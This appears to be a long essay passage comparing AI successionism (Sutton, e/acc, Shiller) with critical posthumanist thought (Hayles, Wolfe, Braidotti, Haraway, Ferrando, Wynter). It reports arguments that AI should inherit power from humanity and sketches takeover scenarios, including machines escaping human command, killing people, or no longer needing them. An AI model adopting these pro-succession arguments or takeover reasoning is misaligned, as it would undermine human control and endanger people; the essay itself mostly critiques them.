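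But we would have to recognise such a mind before it took charge, and if its goods are beyond our understanding, we have no obvious way to distinguish a successor that has found them from one that has gone badly wrong but sounds impressive. It might also have no experiences at all. The e/acc *Notes* dismiss this possibility, claiming that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage, but give little reason to think so. Selection favours whatever works, and nobody knows whether a machine needs consciousness to work well. The cosmologist Martin Rees is more cautious. According to the subtitle of Faggella's interview *Martin Rees*, we should step aside if the machines are conscious.

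The best answer is that refusing to trust a wiser judge is also risky. If a medieval kingdom had been able to fix its values for ever, it would have locked in serfdom and religious persecution, and its rulers would have found our objections as strange as we might find those of an advanced AI. Not everyone who favours succession wants to risk the world on unfamiliar values, either. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is suspicious of anyone who wants to maximise a formal measure of value, such as intelligence or entropy, but can imagine people coming to admire a future AI model because it is compassionate, intelligent and poetic.

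That makes the judgement easier, because we already know what compassion is. But then the successor's goods are no longer beyond us, and we may not have to disappear for them to exist. On Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treated AI systems as tools that could help people become wiser and closer to what is actually good.

Shiller replies that building a good life from scratch will probably be simpler than removing the flaws from ours, because nothing designed our bodies to be easy to repair, and that even improved humans would still need food and space. Someone might object that our flaws make our lives deeper. Shiller grants that a life without obstacles might be happy but meaningless. However, designers could give artificial beings obstacles as well, and humans are very unlikely to have the ideal amount of cancer and bad judgement already. These points about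 resources and design are reasonable, but they are much less persuasive to someone who thinks people are entitled to go on living imperfect lives if they want to.

### Are AI systems our descendants?

Moravec's title suggests that we should feel about intelligent machines as parents feel about their children. Sutton makes the comparison explicitly. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts an essay about people untroubled by the prospect of AI replacing us, in which Sutton asks whether parents would want a button that could switch off a child who did the wrong thing. When asked about AI systems deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton answered that there was nothing "sacred about human DNA".

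In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton treated our kinship with AI systems as partly a choice. In his view, we can call them our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or say that they aren't us and be horrified. He finds it odd that something people feel so strongly about should be a choice.

An academic version of the idea stops short of succession. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that making such beings could give our own lives more meaning, partly because they could provide a "collective afterlife", in which lives somewhat like ours continue after we die. Many human projects do seem to depend on this. A researcher looking for a cure that will take a century needs someone else to finish the work. If artificial offspring could do so, the last humans would lose less than they feared, and the regret of the 100 people in the arithmetic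 above might fall towards zero, though not for anyone whose project was to have grandchildren.

*Why I am not a successionist* denies that replacement by AI would be like ordinary descent. It accepts that humans evolved from earlier apes and that our own descendants may change just as much. But it compares replacement by AI to a hypothetical case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. However admirable the llamas are, they are not the chimpanzees' descendants, and the chimpanzees' line has ended.

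The comparison is unfair to Moravec in one respect, because today's AI systems have learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, whereas the llamas learned nothing from the chimpanzees. If culture is what matters in descent, these systems have a claim to be our heirs that the llamas lack. But this reply is harder for Sutton to use. In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) predicted that future systems would learn from their own experience instead of from human data. They would still come from human designs, but they would inherit less of our culture than today's systems do.

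Patel also argued that even if AI systems count as part of humanity, that doesn't settle whether we should hand them power. Nazis were human too, and people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would be alarmed at handing power to them. Parents who don't plan their children's careers still try to give them good values, and Patel proposed the same attitude to AI. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach, but agreed that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. This is a significant concession, because a parent who accepts it can reasonably ask what the children intend to do, and so can everyone else who will have to live with them.

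### If succession is inevitable, why resist it?

Sutton also told Patel that succession is bound to happen, and gave the reasons in four steps:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

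Patel accepted all four, but they are not equally secure. The first would have to mean that countries can't coordinate well enough to stop, and countries have sometimes managed this without a world government, as when they agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals, though those were far easier to give up than AI would be. The fourth fits the history of humans and chimpanzees better than it fits who holds power in any human parliament. Even if all four hold, Sutton concludes only that power will pass to AI systems or to humans whom AI has augmented. The second outcome is what transhumanists want, and it needn't involve replacement.

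The e/acc writers offer a physical argument for much the same forecast. They draw on the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter driven by a flow of energy can rearrange itself to absorb more of it. In their account, the universe favours arrangements that capture more free energy and turn it into entropy, which is roughly disorder. Living things do this well, and intelligent ones do it better. The writers also treat competitive markets as a kind of intelligence, an idea they associate with the philosopher Nick Land. They argue that intelligence must eventually leave biological bodies to spread to the stars, where most of the energy is, and conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

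One reader replied underneath with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe evidently wills that she die so that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body can feed younger organisms. The doctor spends the appointment explaining how the nutrients circulate. The doctor may be right about every fact but would still be a terrible doctor, because nothing about what is good follows from what physics makes likely. It is also odd for a movement to try to accelerate something it considers inevitable. If people can change how fast the process goes, they can slow it down, and perhaps they can also influence where it leads.

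Sutton's own position is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't rely on the universe having a will. Sutton says that what is bound to happen could still turn out well or badly, and that the question is how to feel about it. He argues that most people have never had much say over nuclear weapons or even their own governments, and that they would do better to look after their families and their own goals than to feel entitled to decide the long-term future of the cosmos. Patel answers that discontent with the present isn't enough, since a Russian tired of the tsar still had reason to ask what kind of change was on offer before joining the Bolsheviks.

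If succession really couldn't be stopped, it would make sense to try for a good successor, as even *Why I am not a successionist* agrees. But advice for making the best of a loss gives nobody a reason to prefer succession while there is still an alternative. Sutton clearly does welcome it. In a 2025 discussion reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, Sutton expected superintelligent agents to be an "unalloyed good". That enthusiasm has to come from one of the other arguments.

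### How many people believe this?

In June 2025, AI researchers, philosophers and technologists met at a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge for a symposium called "Worthy Successor". Faggella's invitation said the subject was the "posthuman transition" rather than artificial general intelligence that remains humanity's tool forever.

A second symposium, held in New York that September, prompted the Vox article mentioned earlier that called for a "new humanism." The symposium was invitation-only, and its speakers included Brad Carson, a former member of Congress. Carson exclaimed that AI should be a tool that lets humans flourish, and that this was still possible. According to the article, this would be a normal thing to say almost anywhere else. Carson's presence also shows that not everyone at the symposium was a successionist, so attendance can't be used to count successionists.

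There isn't good evidence of how common the view is. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whom Futurism quotes, thinks that few people hold it but that those who do are in very influential positions. *Why I am not a successionist* reports an impression that a large fraction of the AI safety community would endorse replacement by a sufficiently good AI. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* calls it one of the less common ways AI developers make peace with their work. In an interview that Qureshi summarises, a guest was troubled that prominent people in Silicon Valley disagree about whether humans should stay in control.

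These are all impressions from people close to the industry, and they don't all concern the same belief. Someone may be willing to accept artificial heirs to humanity in the distant future and still be appalled by a plan to bring this about soon. Teslo's estimate for the safety community concerns handovers rather than replacement. The public's reported dislike of handovers suggests that replacement would be even less popular, but that is an inference. This evidence isn't enough to estimate what percentage of AI researchers or the public supports replacement.

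### Does successionism decenter the human?

Successionists sometimes sound much like critical posthumanists. The e/acc *Notes* criticize anthropocentrism, and Verdon's faction calls itself "post-humanist". Sutton asks us to stop being "human-centric" and to take the point of view of the universe.

Sutton sees history in four great stages: dust gives way to stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and now life gives rise to designed minds. In his account, humans are about to lose their place at the top, but the hierarchy that put them there survives. Humanists have long held that reason raises people above other animals, and Sutton's most advanced beings have more of it. Humans also keep a flattering role as the species that brought about the last great transition and should be proud of it.

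Ranking beings by intelligence also has consequences among humans. According to Slashdot's excerpt, Sutton asked why AI that becomes smarter than people, and so able to be more powerful, shouldn't be more powerful. If that is a good question about machines, a clever minority could ask it about everyone else, and Vox reports an exchange in which Sutton was pressed about group superiority. A successionist might answer that the gap between people is trivial compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence. This answer gives less reason to rank humans against each other, but it still relies on ranking beings by intelligence. Critical posthumanists object to that principle because earlier humanists used it to rank some humans below others.

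Shiller is an exception, because he ranks possible futures by how well their inhabitants live. A contented simpleton could therefore count for more than a miserable genius. Humans have no special claim on this view, but neither do other animals. In a footnote, Shiller finds it about equally plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth, since most wild animals live desperate lives and artificial beings could make better use of the space.

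## Why leading critical posthumanists say decentering is not replacement

The best-known critical posthumanists deny that they want the same future as successionists, although the two groups share much of their vocabulary. They object to Moravec's hopes, and to transhumanism generally, for many of the same reasons that they object to humanism.

### Hayles on uploading and the body

In *How We Became Posthuman*, the literary scholar Hayles (1999) recalls reading a passage in Moravec's *Mind Children* in which a robot surgeon purees a patient's brain, reading the information in each layer and copying it into a computer. When the skull is empty, the patient wakes up inside the machine with the same mind as before. Moravec, a roboticist, offered this as a way for people to survive, but Hayles writes that his dream struck her as a nightmare.

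Moravec has to assume that a mind is a pattern of information, and that the pattern stays the same whatever carries it. Hayles spent six years tracing how people came to find this believable. Part of the answer is Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, published in the 1940s. Shannon measured information by how improbable a message is, ignoring what it means and what carries it. If there are n equally likely messages, each carries log₂ n bits, so the result of a fair coin toss is one bit whether someone shouts it across a room or sends it down a wire. This simplification is useful to a telephone engineer, but Hayles objects that people then applied it to consciousness. By the 1950s the mathematician Norbert Wiener was suggesting that it was possible in theory to telegraph a human being.

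Hayles replies that thinking depends on the body that does it. The human body is the product of a long evolutionary history that intelligent machines don't share, and that history still affects how people think and act. She argues that machines will think differently from us, not that they can't think, and that this difference limits how smoothly humans and machines can merge.

This argument works better against uploading than against succession. If the copy in the computer isn't the patient, the surgeon has killed someone, and Moravec can't reassure us that we might live on as machines. But a successionist doesn't need anyone to survive the change. Sutton's AI systems would be new beings, and a difference between their bodies and ours doesn't show that their lives would be worse.

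Hayles also argues that uploading would extend the old humanist idea of the self instead of leaving it behind. Borrowing from the political theorist C. B. Macpherson, she describes a "liberal humanist subject" who owns himself, owes nothing to society for his abilities and is free from the will of others. He thinks of himself as having a body, not being one. Moravec's patient fits this description because he chooses the operation, throws his body away and gains immortality by mastering technology.

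That is why Hayles can write that the posthuman "does not really mean the end of humanity". In her view, it means the end of a conception of the human that at best fitted those with enough wealth, power and leisure to see themselves as autonomous. She acknowledges that some people mean something more literal, and quotes the cybernetics pioneer Warren McCulloch, who in old age called man about the nastiest of the animals and saw no reason why machines that could have more fun shouldn't take over and enslave us. Hayles asks why people shouldn't resist the posthuman if that is what it means. She answers that we can still develop other versions, and ends the book hoping for some that are "conducive to the long-range survival of humans" and of other life-forms, including artificial ones.

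About ten years later Hayles returned to Moravec in *H-: Wrestling with Transhumanism*, an essay for Metanexus. She doubts that people would love "mind children" as parents love their own, because parental feelings evolved through biological reproduction. She also complains that transhumanists seldom ask who will be left behind, and turns to science fiction writers who do. In Nancy Kress's "Beggars in Spain", genetically altered people who never need to sleep soon outperform everyone else. One of them asks another, Leisha, whether she would give money to a beggar in Spain, and then to a thousand. He means that able people can't make a fair bargain with those who have nothing to offer back. Leisha eventually prefers an "ecology of help", in which people help others who can't repay them and benefit indirectly. Hayles considers this only a modest advance, since Leisha still thinks of society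 as a kind of exchange. The criticism would matter a great deal in a world of superintelligent AI, where humans might have nothing to exchange.

### Wolfe on transhumanism as more humanism

Wolfe (2010), in *What Is Posthumanism?*, an essay introducing his book of the same name, calls his view "posthumanist" rather than "posthuman". He shares many humanist aims, such as respect for disabled people and the protection of animals from cruelty, but thinks humanist concepts get in the way of achieving them. For example, campaigners might argue that chimpanzees deserve protection because they reason and recognise themselves in mirrors. This may help the chimpanzees, but it keeps the reasoning human as the standard and does nothing for an animal or person without those abilities. Wolfe would rather value ways of being for their differences than for how closely they resemble "us".

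Like Herbrechter, Wolfe thinks transhumanists keep the old humanist ideals, and his book calls transhumanism an intensification of humanism. Bostrom more or less agrees that transhumanism comes from humanism. *A More Persistent Posthumanism*, a review of Wolfe's book, explains that Bostrom traces transhumanism to the Renaissance and to Pico della Mirandola, who associated human dignity with our responsibility for shaping ourselves.

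A transhumanist could accept all of this and ask what is wrong with it. Wolfe answers that science has discredited human exceptionalism, but transhumanists can want longer lives without being exceptionalists. The same objection applies to Herbrechter's similar charge. Wolfe's criticism is more convincing against people who think intelligence determines how much a being matters.

Wolfe also warns that people can "do" posthumanism in a humanist way, because what they think about doesn't determine how they think about it. Someone can write about cyborgs, apes and AI systems and still measure each of them against a single ideal of reason. He had the futurist Ray Kurzweil in mind, but the warning also applies to Sutton's ranking of beings by intelligence.

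Wolfe argues that people become who they are through things that aren't human, including their animal inheritance and even language, which he regards as a kind of prosthesis. On his view, humans never held a superior position that a fluent machine could take from them, so such a machine gives nobody a reason to think less of people. It may still feel like a demotion to someone who thinks that language sets humans apart from the rest of nature.

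### Braidotti against Silicon Valley

Critical posthumanism has two targets with different histories. Braidotti (2019) separates the criticism of "Man" as the supposedly universal measure from the criticism of species hierarchy, and wants to pursue both without confusing them. In an undated essay for the Berggruen Institute, Braidotti argues that transhumanists accept only one of these criticisms. In Braidotti's account, they have stopped treating the human brain as the standard because computers outperform it, but they still hold the values of the European Enlightenment and hope to complete its rationalist project. This helps explain how someone can have a low opinion of human beings and still be a humanist in Braidotti's sense.

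Braidotti is equally anxious to separate her view from hatred of humanity. *The Posthuman* (Braidotti, 2013) discusses an eighteen-year-old in Finland who killed eight people at his school in 2007, after posting a video of himself in a T-shirt that read "Humanity is overrated". She insists that philosophical anti-humanism is not misanthropy of this kind. She also says that with the human population approaching eight billion, any talk of extinction seems "downright silly". This is a bad argument. There were billions of passenger pigeons in the nineteenth century and none after 1914, and a nuclear war or an AI takeover could happen even when people are numerous. Braidotti seems to partly recognise this, because she immediately says that Bertrand Russell's Cold War question, whether man has a future, is more relevant than ever.

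Her positive ethics starts from *zoe*, a Greek word for life that she uses for the vital force running through all species. She argues that humans owe something to the other beings they depend on, and that we need to redefine our responsibilities to others, including "newly patented creatures" made with technology. But she doesn't want individual people to dissolve into the flow of life. She quotes Hayles with approval, rejects "trans-humanist escape", and argues that there must still be some kind of subject whom others can hold ethically and politically accountable.

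Braidotti's main objection to Silicon Valley is political. In the Berggruen essay, she writes that transhumanists believe technologies "enhance, improve and ultimately replace the human" but ignore who will own them. She fears that a few companies will gain so much wealth and power that democracy can't survive. She went further on the podcast Extrapolate with Rob Hof, where, according to the host's summary, she described transhumanism as an attempt by tech oligarchies to replace democracy with hierarchical, enslaved societies. She proposes that communities decide democratically how to use enhancement technologies, and says that some may refuse to become posthuman.

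She defines her opponents too broadly. She names Elon Musk as the movement's most visible political spokesperson and Bostrom as one of its chief scientists, but neither is a clear example of someone who wants the human replaced. Larry Page called Musk speciesist for worrying about humanity's fate, and Bostrom's best-known book is a warning about superintelligent AI. The worry about concentrated power doesn't depend on these examples, however, because an oligarch who loves humanity can still leave most people without a say.

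### Haraway, kin and fewer births

Haraway's 1985 essay "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" is a founding text of critical posthumanism, although it never uses the word "posthuman", as Literariness' *Posthumanist Criticism* (2018) points out. Haraway argued that the boundaries between human and animal, organism and machine, and the physical and non-physical had broken down. She used the cyborg, part organism and part machine, to represent life without those boundaries. The image understandably appealed to technologists, but she wasn't predicting that people would turn into machines.

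Herbrechter thinks that theorists of the 1980s and 1990s were a little naive to celebrate hybrids as subversive while companies were learning to sell them. The leaders of today's tech giants "love the idea of cyborgisation". Haraway herself moved on from cyborgs to write about dogs and people, who have shaped each other over thousands of years, in her *Companion Species Manifesto* (2003). She later wrote that she had never wanted to be posthuman. She had come to think that transhumanists could too easily claim "posthuman" as a name for the next stage of evolution. Herbrechter sees continuity in her work, but also a decision to side with whatever seems most threatened.

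Taking that side led Haraway to the position hardest to reconcile with the claim that decentering is harmless to humans. In *Staying with the Trouble* (2016) she adopted the slogan "Make Kin Not Babies". She wants people to form lasting bonds of care with non-relatives, including members of other species, and to have far fewer children. She hopes the human population might fall from more than eight billion today to two or three billion over a couple of centuries. In a speculative story that closes the book, every new child has at least three parents.

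Shiller's plan for replacing humanity also relies on people choosing to have fewer children. The resemblance is uncomfortable, but the aims are very different. Haraway wants to make room for other living things and to give each child more people to care for it, and she proposes no successor to humanity. Her figure of two or three billion is roughly the number of people alive between the late 1920s and 1960, when humanity was in no danger of dying out. A smaller population needn't be disempowered either, since control over the future doesn't depend on having eight billion people.

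The feminist theorist Sophie Lewis, an admirer of the cyborg essay, objected in 2017 that Haraway was blaming human numbers for damage that capitalism does. Lewis also worried about the history of population control, whose burdens have fallen heavily on poor and non-white women. Haraway knows that history and rejects coercion. But a successionist may also ask why, if people should have fewer children so that butterflies can flourish, they shouldn't have fewer still so that AI systems can. Haraway can answer that humans destroyed the butterflies' habitat and owe them some of it back, whereas nobody has taken anything from AI systems that don't exist yet. She can also say that making kin requires people to do it. These answers distinguish her view from replacement, but they leave open how far human numbers could fall before the loss became too great.

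### Herbrechter on "post-" and "anti-"

In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter writes that humans have a special responsibility not to "argue themselves out of the picture" in a time of crisis. He therefore defends a "post-" anthropocentrism, which he says is not straightforwardly "anti-". He also opposes putting humans back at the centre, which he mocks as a programme to "make the human great again".

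Herbrechter's wording isn't consistent. Later in the same text he says that critical posthumanists can't afford to be radically antihumanist, and certainly not antihuman, "only antianthropocentric". The two passages are compatible if he means that people should oppose treating humans as the measure of everything, without opposing humans or pretending that they can step outside a human point of view. Similarly, he thinks writers can imagine a world without us but still write to affect human readers, since otherwise there would be little point. In his 2013 definition, which he repeats in *Critical Posthumanism*, the critical posthumanist also tries to think the "end of the human" without lapsing into apocalyptic mysticism or new hopes of transcendence.

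Herbrechter argues that humans have a special responsibility because their actions now threaten the biosphere and they can make decisions that would protect as many of its inhabitants as possible. Similarly, a driver who has caused a crash has duties that the bystanders don't have, but this doesn't imply that the driver is a superior person. So giving humans this responsibility doesn't require a return to human exceptionalism.

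Herbrechter also acknowledges a weakness in his own movement. Many posthumanists believe that technology made us human, as our ancestors evolved along with their tools. Hayles calls a version of this idea "virtually irrefutable". Herbrechter thinks that posthumanists who accept it too uncritically score "a bit of an own goal", because a transhumanist can reply that a species which has always been technological has no reason to resist becoming more so. He would rather examine each technology separately and ask what it does to people and their world. That seems right, because the fact that humans have always used technology is not a reason to accept every new one.

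### Rejecting a ranking or reversing it

Despite their differences, these writers share an argument. People who deny that humans rank above other beings may want to reverse the ranking, with AI at the top and humans somewhere below, or they may want to stop ranking altogether. Successionists who think the most intelligent beings should inherit the future still have a ranking, and it favours AI. Critical posthumanists want to give up ranking, which doesn't imply that humans are inferior, just as denying that the French are better than the Germans doesn't imply that the Germans are better than the French. *Transcendent Conformity* applies this to transhumanism, arguing that rejecting hierarchy also casts doubt on the idea of "uplift" into a higher successor species.

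The distinction between decentering and replacement is a good answer to the claim that posthumanism endorses replacement, but not everyone accepts that it describes the movement correctly. According to *The discipline and the normative deficit* (2024), transhumanists picture humans developing along a continuous scale, whereas posthumanists hold that something different will supersede the human. Some posthumanists may hold that view, but it is very hard to reconcile with what Hayles, Wolfe and Herbrechter wrote.

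The answer is less effective against Shiller, who compares the welfare in possible futures instead of ranking kinds of being. A posthumanist who rejects his conclusion has to object to adding up welfare in this way. Wolfe offers the start of an objection. He values ways of being for what is unique about them, and many contented machines don't obviously make up for losing something unique. He would still have to explain how much uniqueness matters when the machines' lives would be much better than human lives.

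### Does this give a reason to resist replacement?

A successionist can also retreat to a weaker claim, that replacement would be no better than human survival but that nobody should resist it. Refusing to rank humans and AI systems does not rebut this claim. If neither ranks above the other, a world of machines is no better than a world of people, but we don't yet have a reason to call it worse. Pointing out that humans and machines are entangled does not rebut the claim either. In *The Posthumanities in an Era of Unexpected Consequences*, Braidotti and Fuller describe the ways in which the posthuman condition connects different beings as "normatively neutral but loaded with implications", and those implications still have to be worked out.

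Each of these thinkers offers some material for doing so. Braidotti's demand for democratic decisions covers the same cases as the objection from lack of consent. It counts against a takeover, but it helps much less if communities vote for a handover or gradually lose their influence while the voting continues. Her Berggruen essay closes with John Donne's line that any man's death diminishes me, which suggests that she would mourn humanity's disappearance however it happened. Many people share that sentiment, but she doesn't turn it into an argument about AI successors.

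Appeals to difference and diversity are stronger arguments against human extinction than against disempowerment. Wolfe could object to the loss of a unique way of being. Herbrechter might extend his solidarity to technological life forms if nobody deems them above biodiversity, so he could object to machines that crowd out everything else. But a few million well-fed people on a reserve would preserve all or most of the human way of being and still have no say over the future. Posthumanists could reply that governing themselves is part of how humans live. If so, they need to defend self-government, which is awkward given Hayles's views.

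Herbrechter's claim that humans have a special responsibility comes closest to a reason for them to keep power, because people can't protect the biosphere if they have no say in decisions. However, the responsibility rests partly on humans' ability to make those decisions. If AI systems became better able to protect other species, a supporter of handing power to AI could say that the responsibility should pass to those systems. Herbrechter might answer that it also rests on the damage humans have done, and that people can't meet a duty to repair damage by leaving the work to someone else. This is plausible up to a point, but people who cause damage are sometimes right to hire someone more skilled to repair it.

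Hayles poses the greatest difficulty because she criticises the demand for human control itself. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that judgement is a uniquely human function and that people have a duty not to surrender it to computers. Hayles answers that some programs may already judge more accurately than people. She also thinks that his demand depends on the liberal humanist picture of a conscious self in command, but that conscious agency has never really been "in control". She proposes a "dynamic partnership", rather than mastery, between humans and intelligent machines.

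Hayles's best example comes from Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation on large ships. When one navy vessel lost its steam-powered steering, the navigators had to calculate its position with charts and pocket calculators. Hutchins found that the group had settled into a workable method before any member realised what the method was. Hayles infers that thinking takes place across people and their equipment, and that sharing decisions with machines continues something humans have done for thousands of years.

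She may well be right that no single mind was in charge of that ship. But the sailors wanted to get somewhere, and their actions affected where the ship went. If the equipment had set the course regardless of what they wanted, they would have lost something important, even though none of them had ever been the ship's master. A posthumanist can therefore give up the fantasy of mastery and still object to disempowerment. But she has to explain why the sailors' wishes should count, and the idea of a partnership doesn't settle what happens when one partner no longer needs the other.

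## What posthumanists have said about AI takeover

Critical posthumanists have written a great deal about cyborgs and very little about AI systems seizing power. The few who discuss that prospect do so briefly, and they disagree. Francesca Ferrando thinks the usual takeover story misleads people about where the danger lies. Hayles thinks machines free of human control would probably try to exterminate us. Herbrechter doubts that AI could ever replace us unless people let it.

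### Ferrando on the lost crown

In the essay "Who is Afraid of Artificial Intelligence?", published in *HumaniTies and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the philosopher Ferrando discusses a story familiar from Western media, in which machines act like servants while quietly taking the planet from humans. Ferrando calls it an anthropocentric tale about "us" losing the "ontological crown", and asks which humans "we" are. Racism and sexism have kept many people from political power, and Ferrando argues that these people can't lose a status they were never allowed to have.

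Ferrando also distrusts the sharp division between humans and machines, and groups it with other rigid pairs, such as male and female or white and black, that people have used to justify dominating others. Someone can accept this history and still need to distinguish humans from machines. A trade unionist can ask whether workers or owners will control a factory without claiming that they are different kinds of being, and someone can likewise ask whether people or AI systems will control a government.

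Ferrando also complains that fear of AI can bring about what people fear. The example is Elon Musk's company Neuralink, which develops implants to connect brains to computers. Musk has argued that without such technology AI may come to treat humans like house pets. Ferrando sums up the message as "become technology, or die out", and warns that people who accept it would give private companies access to their brain activity. Ferrando objects to adopting implants out of fear, not to implants as such, and mentions that deep brain stimulation already helps people with Parkinson's disease.

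This is a good criticism of Musk's remedy, and the history of AI partly supports the wider point. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he feared what Google might do with AI, and OpenAI then did a lot to speed up the race. But a prophecy fulfils itself only when people's belief in it helps cause the event, as when fear of a petrol shortage empties the petrol stations. The takeover argument is mostly about goals that training produces by accident, and training could produce them even if nobody had ever told a story about evil robots.

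In one part of the essay, Ferrando argues that AI has already taken over. Much of humanity couldn't survive without electricity and machines, and the commercial food supply relies heavily on AI. Hackers showed how vulnerable this makes people in May 2021, when they forced the shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel pipeline. Ferrando means this as a wake-up call, and explicitly not as a reason to accept AI as it is. But calling dependence a takeover obscures how a real takeover would differ. People who can't live without electricity can still vote on who runs the grid, and losing that vote would be a further loss.

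Ferrando concludes that "Anthropocentrism will not save humanity", and that humans can save themselves only by understanding that they are part of a planet and of ecological and technological networks. Ferrando assumes that humanity is worth saving, so the essay doesn't support successionism. It is less clear how this understanding would help, since greater awareness might persuade people not to build a dangerous system but wouldn't stop one that was already running. Ferrando's most practical remark is a single sentence agreeing with Musk that a regulatory body is "certainly needed", without describing what the body should do.

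### Whose humanity?

The question of who "we" are has a longer history in Black and feminist thought. In one of the best-known versions, *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom*, the Jamaican novelist and theorist Sylvia Wynter (2003) uses "Man" to name the Western middle class's conception of the human. She argues that Man "overrepresents itself as if it were the human itself". In her view, one group has passed off its picture of itself as a description of everybody, which is also Herbrechter's complaint about humanists.

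Applied to AI, the argument is roughly that when the head of an AI company warns that humanity may lose control of its future, we can ask who has that control now. A garment worker in Dhaka has almost no influence over the world economy and none over what AI companies build. If "humanity's control" means the control of a few governments and firms, then defending it means defending an arrangement that already excludes her, and she might reasonably wonder why she should help.

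But Wynter doesn't conclude that it would be all right for humans to lose control. She describes a struggle between securing the well-being of Man and securing the well-being of the whole human species, and therefore its "full cognitive and behavioral autonomy". Wynter wasn't writing about AI, but an AI takeover would defeat the second aim as surely as the first. People who have never had much autonomy would lose the chance to gain it. Anyone who shares Wynter's hopes therefore has a strong reason to resist disempowerment, whether or not they like the people in charge today.

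Katherine McKittrick, quoted by Global Social Theory, describes Wynter's work as "undoing and unsettling – not replacing or occupying" Western conceptions of the human. Wynter wants to undo a conception, and the people it left out are meant to still be there afterwards. The subtitle of her essay begins "Towards the Human, After Man", which uses "after" much as Herbrechter uses "post-".

Braidotti is easier to misread. She opens *The Posthuman* by observing that some of us "are not even considered fully human now", let alone in the past. In a 2019 interview with the Harvard Graduate School of Design, she mentioned women, LGBTQ+ people, colonised people and the descendants of slaves who ask why they should care about the present crisis if nobody ever considered them fully human. She was reporting other people's resentment, though out of context her remarks look like indifference to humanity's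 fate. She said that she respects this resentment and supports it politically, but that most of her own work has gone into "bridge-building", because "We are in this convergence together".

She was writing about the convergence of automation and the mass extinction of species, not an AI takeover, but her reason for acting would apply to both. She said that we owe it to the perseverance of our own existence and to that of future generations.

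The obvious reply to the resentful question is that extinction would kill everyone. *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, a sceptical 2023 Truthdig article, summarises the scenario that worries "AI doomers", in which an AI system with the wrong goals kills everyone, including people in the Amazon rainforest and northern Siberia, because it has another use for the atoms in their bodies. People who never had a share in ruling the planet would die alongside those who did, and if anything their deaths would be a greater injustice, because they would have had even less say in whether anyone built the system.

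A takeover that left people alive is a harder case, because someone who already lives under a brutal dictator might see it as a change of master, and might even prefer the new one. The best answer is that domination by humans has so far been reversible. Enslaved people in Haiti drove out their French rulers, and dozens of colonies won independence in the twentieth century. These rulers needed other people's work and couldn't watch everyone at once. A sufficiently capable AI system might have neither weakness, in which case the dictator's subjects would probably lose the chance that they or their children could overthrow their ruler.

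In gradual disempowerment, people with the least power may also be the first to lose it. A garment worker who owns no shares loses her main source of influence, the threat of a strike, once machines can sew as well as she can. The factory's owner still has an income and perhaps a friend in government. By contrast, a farmer who lives mostly on what she grows depends less on distant institutions, so she may notice the change later than an office worker in London. But she too would have little protection if an AI-run company wanted her land.

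Ferrando's question matters more when people choose a remedy. Governments might try to prevent a takeover by giving permanent control of advanced AI to two or three trusted companies. That could keep some humans in charge but leave nearly everyone else without that power.

### Hayles on machines that direct themselves

In *Bacteria to AI* (2025), Hayles argues that a main cause of the planet's environmental crises is human hubris, in that people believe their minds are superior and entitle them to exploit everything else. She replies that cognition is far more widespread than consciousness. Bacteria and plants take in information and act on it without being conscious, and she thinks some computer systems also have cognitive abilities.

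Hayles uses the word *technosymbiosis* for the idea that humans and intelligent machines will from now on evolve together. Biologists call a relationship symbiotic when two species live in close proximity. In The Good Robot's podcast interview *Symbiosis From Bacteria to AI with N. Katherine Hayles* (2025), she gives the example of an egret that perches on a cow and eats the insects on its back, which benefits both animals. But she points out that biologists also count parasites as symbionts, and that technosymbiosis likewise includes the possibility of harm.

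Hayles made the extent of this harm clear in a short note she wrote in February 2025 for a blog that asks authors to describe page 99 of their books. On that page, she considers a prediction by the environmentalist James Lovelock, who also proposed that the Earth regulates itself somewhat like a living organism. Lovelock expected intelligent machines to write their own code, escape human command, and then enlist humans to help keep the Earth cool. According to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*, he told readers not to panic, because the machines would have an incentive to conserve us.

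Hayles calls this "wistful". She thinks machines of this kind are very unlikely to want humans as partners after what humans have done to the climate, and are "far more likely" to try to exterminate them as soon as possible.

Few AI safety researchers put it more bluntly than Hayles does here, and her remark shows that a posthumanist need not be relaxed about AI. But she is discussing machines that have already become free of human commands, and she calls prediction a "risky game" in the same note, so the remark doesn't show that a takeover is coming. Her reason is also rather weak. Our record on the climate suggests that we would make poor partners in cooling the planet, but a machine might not care about the climate, and it might find us too unimportant to kill. A better reason, from the takeover argument, is that humans might switch the machines off.

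Hayles writes that technosymbiosis implies that each partner depends on the other. At present that is true, and it gives people some protection. AI systems need people to make their chips and keep the power stations running, so a system that killed everyone tomorrow would soon stop working. But robots could gradually take over these jobs. People would then still depend on AI systems, but the systems would no longer need people and could end the partnership. The fact that two species evolved together is little evidence that both will continue to benefit.

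In interviews about the book, Hayles defends the human individual more readily than one might expect. In *When We Became Posthuman* (Damiani, 2025), she gives the example of Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train. The bacteria in Anna's body die with her, so Hayles argues that Anna must have made the decision as an individual, however much those bacteria influence human behaviour in general. Hayles told The Good Robot that boundaries between organisms matter because individual organisms strive to go on living. She also wants to recover what was valuable in liberal humanism, whose picture of the self she sharply criticised in 1999.

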